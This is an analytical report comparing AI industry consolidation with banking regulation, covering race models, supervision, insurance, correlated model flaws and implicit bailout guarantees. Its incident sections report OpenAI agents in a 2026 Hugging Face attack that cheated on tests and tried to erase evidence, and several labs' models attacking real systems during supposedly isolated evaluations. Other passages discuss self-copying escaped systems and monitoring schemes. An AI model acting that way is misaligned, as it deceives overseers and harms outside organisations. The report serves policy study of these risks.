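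An agreed pace of AI development would resemble a ceiling on deposit rates more than a merger, because it would limit what developers compete on without reducing their number. It may also share the weaknesses of Regulation Q, which capped deposit rates in the United States. Developers might race on whatever the rule does not cover, as banks competed for depositors with gifts such as toasters, and customers might switch to foreign models, as savers moved to mutual funds.

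The agreement would also protect incumbents. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that costly rules would keep out new companies and benefit Anthropic. Under the franchise-value argument, protected profits make companies more cautious, so protecting incumbents could also be a reason to support the proposal. But race models suggest that most of the reduction in risk would come from the limit on speed, and a rule could include that limit without making entry expensive. American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a pact between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

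Congress could solve that problem by setting the pace of AI development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses in January 2027. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, some legislators want to go further and ban systems too powerful for people to control.

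### Supervising a few developers

Regulators can apply rules to each AI model when a company releases it, or to the company as a whole, as bank supervisors do. The Hugging Face attack is an argument for supervising companies. About 95% of the 1,200 agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, so a rule limited to released products would have missed most of them. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release.

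Company-wide supervision takes many expert staff, so supervising fewer AI companies would take fewer people. But a merger would save few staff, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced American models. Iceland's bank supervisor failed even though it had only three important banks to watch. Inquiries after 2008 found deference and political pressure in bank supervision, and both could be worse if a government depended on a single AI project.

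The first arrangements for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, limit what the evaluators can see and publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. A less trusted tier of evaluators needs permission to publish.

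Evaluators' independence is harder to secure than their access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, for part of this work, and that the two expect to invest at least $1 billion each over five years. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

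Consolidation could make these problems worse. A paid evaluator of a single national project depends on it entirely, whereas one with several clients can lose one and still have the others. An employee who reports misconduct can look for work at a competitor only if there is one. An evaluator who sees several developers can compare them, as a bank supervisor compares the loans of similar banks. Outside evaluators are more useful if the authorities act on what they find. Amodei's plan would let the authorities block the training or use of a model under certain conditions, a power closer to that of a bank supervisor.

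### What could play the part of capital

In Corbae and Levine's model, a tight limit on leverage removes most of the extra risk that comes with competition. If AI had an equivalent, governments could keep several developers and still get much of the safety of having only one. The equivalent would have to absorb losses and give owners something to lose, as bank capital does.

Compulsory insurance might do part of both jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that frontier developers insure against catastrophe, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and police each other through it. They would have a reason to do so, because each member would pay for the others' accidents.

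The difficulty with insurance is the size of the possible damage. If insurers in the example covered £100 billion of damage, a fair premium would rise by £1 billion when a developer added one percentage point to the risk, far less than the £21 billion the developer would gain by skipping the precaution. Full cover for £9,000 billion of damage would raise the premium by £90 billion, which would change the decision, but no insurer could pay such a claim. Legal liability is limited in the same way, since a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A premium that ignored risk, as deposit insurance premiums did in the 1980s, would be even worse.

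Another candidate is a minimum amount of safety research. Gan tested one by raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%, because the labs responded by speeding up. Adding a common limit on capability research lowered it to 4%. A bank's capital requirement works better in Corbae and Levine's model because it puts more of the owners' money at risk and limits how much the bank can grow. Safety research makes a lab's work less dangerous but doesn't reduce what the lab gains by arriving first.

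Better governance also seems to help less than it does in banking. In Gan's model, impatience accounts for only 0.25 of the 8.3 points that each of three labs requires, so even a perfectly patient lab would race. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Long-term shareholders might accept that balance and still want the company to win.

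The closest equivalent to a leverage limit is Amodei's fifth rule, under which the authorities could stop a developer from training or using a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Like a leverage limit, it would restrict growth directly, and it would apply to every developer. But a supervisor can divide a bank's capital by its assets, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring safeguards. Even in banking the choice of measure matters, as UBS's thin capital before 2008 showed. A compulsory waiting period would be much cruder, but a regulator with access to a developer's records could check compliance by counting days.

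## Shared flaws and state backing in consolidated AI development

Race models describe how careful each AI developer would be. The danger to everyone else also depends on whether developers would fail together. Suppose the two specialised banks in the earlier example are instead AI developers, each with a 10% chance of failing, and that a merger changes the risks as it did for the banks. A developer fails here if it loses control of a powerful system or has one stolen.

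### One failure or all of them

Any single failure would be catastrophic if, for example, an escaped system could copy itself faster than anyone could shut the copies down. The relevant risk would then be the chance that at least one developer fails. That chance is 19% with two developers and 2% with one, so consolidation would be much safer.

If a surviving developer can contain or repair the other's failure, the relevant risk is that all developers fail. That chance is 1% with two developers and 2% with one, so keeping them separate is safer. The survivor might help track down copies of a stolen model or fix the software flaws it was exploiting.

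Most failures probably lie somewhere between these cases. One developer fails alone 18% of the time, so if u is the share of those failures that the survivor cannot contain, the chance of a catastrophe with two developers is

1% + 18% × u.

This is more than 2% if u is above about 5.6%. Taken at face value, the example therefore favours consolidation unless the surviving developer can contain more than 94% of the other's failures. Adding developers widens the gap between the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all fail. With five independent developers, these chances are 41% and one in 100,000.

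How much a survivor could contain depends on whether the damage can be undone. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, adapt bank risk models to AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers. They conclude that when harm is irreversible, detecting a problem does not help and only prevention works. This follows largely from their assumption that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action in time. If that assumption holds for the worst AI failures, a careful survivor would help little, and the 19% is the figure to worry about.

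### What a merger does to flaws

The 2% figure may not hold for AI. The merged bank is safer because gains on one asset can offset losses on the other. A merged AI project would probably train one model rather than own half of each developer's, so there would be no second model to offset a serious flaw in the first.

The risk depends on how the merged project combines the two developers' methods. If it uses only one developer's approach, its chance of failure stays at 10%. If it applies both sets of safeguards to the same model, and a failure has to get past both, the chance could fall to 1%. If it builds a system from both developers' components and a flaw in either is fatal, the chance rises to 19%. The risk after a merger could therefore be anywhere in the range that separate developers span.

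Separate developers might also share flaws. In one case in the table, there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw brings both developers down, and the rest of each developer's 10% risk is independent. The table shows how the chance of a catastrophe depends on how many single failures the survivor can contain.

| Arrangement | Survivor contains none | Survivor contains three in four | Survivor contains all |
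|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, unrelated flaws | 19% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Two developers, some shared flaws | 14.7% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| One project, flaws average out as in the bank example | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One project using one developer's methods | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If merging does not reduce the risk below 10%, two developers are safer than one as long as the surviving developer can contain more than half of single failures. Shared flaws do not change that threshold, but they narrow the difference in risk between the two arrangements. The comparison also assumes that each developer's risk stays at 10%. If race pressure raised it to 20%, there would be a 4% chance that both fail and a 36% chance that at least one fails.

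The case for consolidation therefore depends less on the arithmetic of the bank example than on whether a merged AI project would have fewer fatal flaws and whether separate developers' flaws are independent of one another. There is some evidence on the second question.

### When many users rely on the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its mistakes affect all its users at once.

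Suppose qualified applicants each apply to the same three firms. A shared screening tool rejects 10% of them, while each firm's own staff would reject 20%. Each firm makes fewer mistakes with the tool, but 10% of qualified applicants would be rejected by all three firms, compared with 0.8% if the staff decided independently.

Using tools from different companies might solve this, but only if the tools make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 language models. Their main test measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42%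 and 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accuracy had a larger effect on similarity. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about two percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by more than 13 points, regardless of who built them. Proposals to consolidate AI development concern the most capable models, whose mistakes were the most alike.

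In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues let each firm interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture benefits applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from.

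Shared mistakes also weaken the argument that rivals can check each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. A developer that used its own AI to look for faults in a competitor's could miss the faults both AIs share. In the table, this would lower the share of failures that a survivor can contain.

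Running more copies of one model adds even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents running the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, averaged about 0.68. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

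For ten agents this gives about 1.4, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5, however many agents join. The group of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same result for losses. In their model, a flaw in a shared AI model sets a minimum level of risk that does not fall as the number of agents grows.

They also point out that a monoculture attracts attackers. Suppose it costs £5 million to find a flaw in a model, and exploiting it yields £100,000 from each firm that uses the model. If 200 firms use one model, the flaw is worth £20 million. If they are spread evenly over ten unrelated models, each flaw is worth £2 million, less than it costs to find. But if the ten models share the flaw, the attacker gets the £20 million anyway.

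These studies show that models resemble each other, but not how likely two developers are to suffer a disaster together. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of monoculture depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree on more than a third of their mistakes. Picking the same wrong answer in a test is also very different from losing control of a system. The results are best read as a reason to doubt that different companies' models have unrelated flaws.

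### The incidents of 2026

Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that investigators found they had cheated on tests and tried to hide or erase evidence. Most of the agents in the test ran on the same internal model, so they had a common exposure. They also exchanged thousands of messages, so one agent's behaviour could spread to others, much as trouble spreads between banks. It is unclear from the published accounts how much each of these factors contributed. Either way, running hundreds of agents did not protect OpenAI against the flaws of one model.

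Another set of incidents showed that separate developers can have common exposures. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, ran evaluations for several developers in environments that it had meant to cut off from the internet, but some were connected by mistake. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had been told they were in a simulation, and they attacked real organisations' systems.

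In the case that Irregular describes in most detail, its engineers invented a company for the models to attack, and the name matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, which made it hard to spot. It adds that the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily break into it. The models could fail in the same way without a common design, given enough skill, the same instructions and the same faulty environment.

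The developers disclosed the incidents one at a time, starting with Anthropic on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta followed within a week. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. She argues that the story is about managing suppliers rather than what AI can do, because the incidents came from one faulty test environment and not from four developers separately losing control of their models.

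Irregular similarly says that the disclosures concern one underlying issue, not materially separate incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic alone reported three incidents. One involved a malicious contribution to a public software library, and in another a model scanned thousands of targets before breaking into a company. For judging concentration, the two descriptions are compatible, since one common exposure can produce several failures.

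The problem also extended beyond one contractor. OpenAI disclosed an incident in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately left internet access on to make the tests realistic. Using several testing companies would therefore have reduced the shared exposure but not removed it, because testers may make similar choices.

A merger would probably not have helped, because a single project that hired Irregular would have had the same faulty environment, and no other developer would have been checking. Anthropic says it found its incidents by reviewing its own test records on 23 and 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then disabled the test and says it informed the affected developers in late July. This sequence suggests that one developer's review alerted its competitors to a fault they shared. It is an example of a survivor helping to contain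 a failure, though the failure was minor and reversible.

### Supervising the whole system

Most current AI safety rules apply to one model or one company at a time, much as bank supervision mostly focused on individual banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes borrowing from the rules introduced after the crisis, which also address risks that build up across many institutions. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally, because these are usually their most capable and least regulated.

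In the plan's first step, developers' staff, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities, thefts or signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a team of specialists with a plan prepared in advance. It would also look for signs that several developers had the same problem, such as one trick that defeated two companies' safeguards within a short period. Mehta lists possible links between developers, including shared training data, cloud providers, software tools and evaluation suites. Such a coordinator could have learned in July 2026 that four developers shared a fault.

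The second part imitates capital requirements. Three scores would decide how strictly a developer must isolate, test and audit a system. "Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much harm a system could do:

C × A × R,

where C is the computing power used to train it, A is its autonomy and R is how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A system with C of 100, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 scores 40. Sealed off so that R is 0.02, it would score 1.6, so Mehta sets a minimum for R in the most capable systems.

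Another score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the system misbehave, with less weight for testers who are not independent or have little access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour spent only sending it questions. The last score measures how consistently the system follows its safety rules under pressure.

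Developers whose failure would have wide effects would face stricter requirements, as banks on the Financial Stability Board's list do. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry, as some bank capital rules do when credit is growing fast. Developers would need plans for shutting down dangerous systems, modelled on the "living wills" that large banks prepare.

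Mehta raises many of the objections himself. AI has no equivalent of a bank's audited capital, or of the investors who constantly reprice a bank's risk, giving supervisors a second opinion. AI capabilities can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors less time to think. And no central bank can step in after an AI disaster the way it can lend to banks during a run. Scores built on weak estimates might therefore give false reassurance. Mehta replies that he is copying the purpose of the bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises should test the scores before anyone relies on them.

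Developers would also try to game the scores. Banks have gamed risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions in their own models, and regulators now require a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes a similar standard method for AI. Large companies might also capture the coordinator, or a government might use it to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. The American agencies Mehta has in mind lack the power to require such reports, so his plan would start as a voluntary pilot.

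The main score would also partly miss the kind of shared increase in risk that the plan is meant to catch, because Mehta measures a system's autonomy and reach relative to the highest levels seen in the industry so far. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous in the same year, each one's A would stay the same, and the score would rise only if computing power did. Fixed scales would avoid this, though someone would have to revise them often.

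Nagaraj and Lee would put less weight on monitoring. They recommend limiting how much the economy depends on any single model before problems occur, because in their framework monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared flaw. That advice counts against a single project whose model everyone uses. It is less useful for deciding how many developers there should be, because several similar models can leave users with much the same exposure.

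### Implicit guarantees for AI developers

AI developers do not have an established implicit guarantee like that of the largest banks, but people have discussed a possible one since November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government could "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans. Taxpayers would be liable if OpenAI defaulted, so lenders would offer it better terms (Dataconomy, 2025). On $100 billion of loans, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save OpenAI $1 billion a year.

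Friar withdrew the word within hours, saying it had "muddied the point". The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). However, OpenAI had asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity in a letter to the White House that October. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the company she was concerned it was laying the groundwork for guarantees. Support for an industry's suppliers is different from a promise to rescue one company, though a company as large as OpenAI could benefit from both.

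David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. ITPro quotes him as saying that America had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place". This is a strong argument against a guarantee, but it works only if there are several developers. A government with a single national project could not make it, and investors would know that.

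Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from seeming indispensable even if no rescue ever comes, because the impression attracts lenders and partners and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support. He attributes the impression to the stock market's dependence on enthusiasm for AI, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and the technology's real strategic value. OpenAI has become so closely identified with the industry that a government might struggle to let the company fail while protecting the rest of the industry.

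Leicht nonetheless doubts that a bailout would happen. Developers employ few people compared with the carmakers that the United States rescued in 2008 and 2009, and other companies could take over their data centres and staff. A rescue would be unpopular, and a crash would cast doubt on the claim that AI was too valuable to lose. His point about data centres is a real difference from banking, where a failure can freeze payments and spread panic within days, but it would apply less to a developer whose models ran essential services that nobody else could provide.

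A government that owned shares in an AI developer would lose money if the company collapsed, which could make it more reluctant to let the company fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes talks in 2026 about giving the government shares in OpenAI, perhaps through a fund that would pay citizens directly.

AI companies are also increasingly tied to each other. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an IMF count of fourteen deals since 2023 in which companies provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. When suppliers finance their customers, one company's failure can spread to the others, as in the models of lending between banks. But investors do not seem to expect a general rescue. Horowitz reports that the price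 of insuring $100 of debt issued by CoreWeave, a cloud company that serves AI developers, had risen to about $13 a year, which is more than lenders would pay if they counted on the state.

A guarantee could also weaken safety. The merged project in the earlier example took a £3 billion precaution because skipping it would have added an expected loss of £9 billion. If its owners expected the state to preserve three-quarters of the project's value after a disaster, their expected loss would be only £2.25 billion, and they would skip the precaution. If the state protected only creditors, as at Continental Illinois, the owners would remain mostly as cautious as before. The greater risk may be that a government that relies on one project for defence and public services hesitates to switch off an unsafe system.

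Critics have proposed ways to make a government's refusal to rescue an AI developer more believable. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges governments to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* recommends more competition and suggests that public services keep ways of working without AI so they don't depend on any one model. Such preparations are more convincing than a promise because they reduce the harm done if a developer fails.

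### The missing record of failures

Economists who study banks have records of thousands of failures, many from the Depression. They can compare banks that failed with those that survived and estimate how likely a bank with given features is to fail. Even so, they have not settled how competition affects stability. AI has no record of catastrophic failures, so nobody can estimate the 10% in the example, let alone the chance that two developers would fail together.

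A clean record is so far only weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance of one every year, and their risks were independent, the chance of all twenty developer-years passing safely would still be 12%. If they shared the same flaws and could only fail together, the twenty developer-years would amount to four independent observations, and the chance of a clean record would be 66%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety when developers have more in common.

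Near misses could fill part of the gap if developers reported them consistently. Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, named the models in its own tests, counted the incidents and said when it detected them, according to The Record. Mehta notes that bank supervisors needed decades of regulatory reporting before they could measure how closely banks were connected. Small incidents may also be a poor guide to large ones. Most of the 2026 breaches exploited weak passwords and other basic faults, so a record of them would not show whether several developers' systems might fail in a way none of their tests had looked for.
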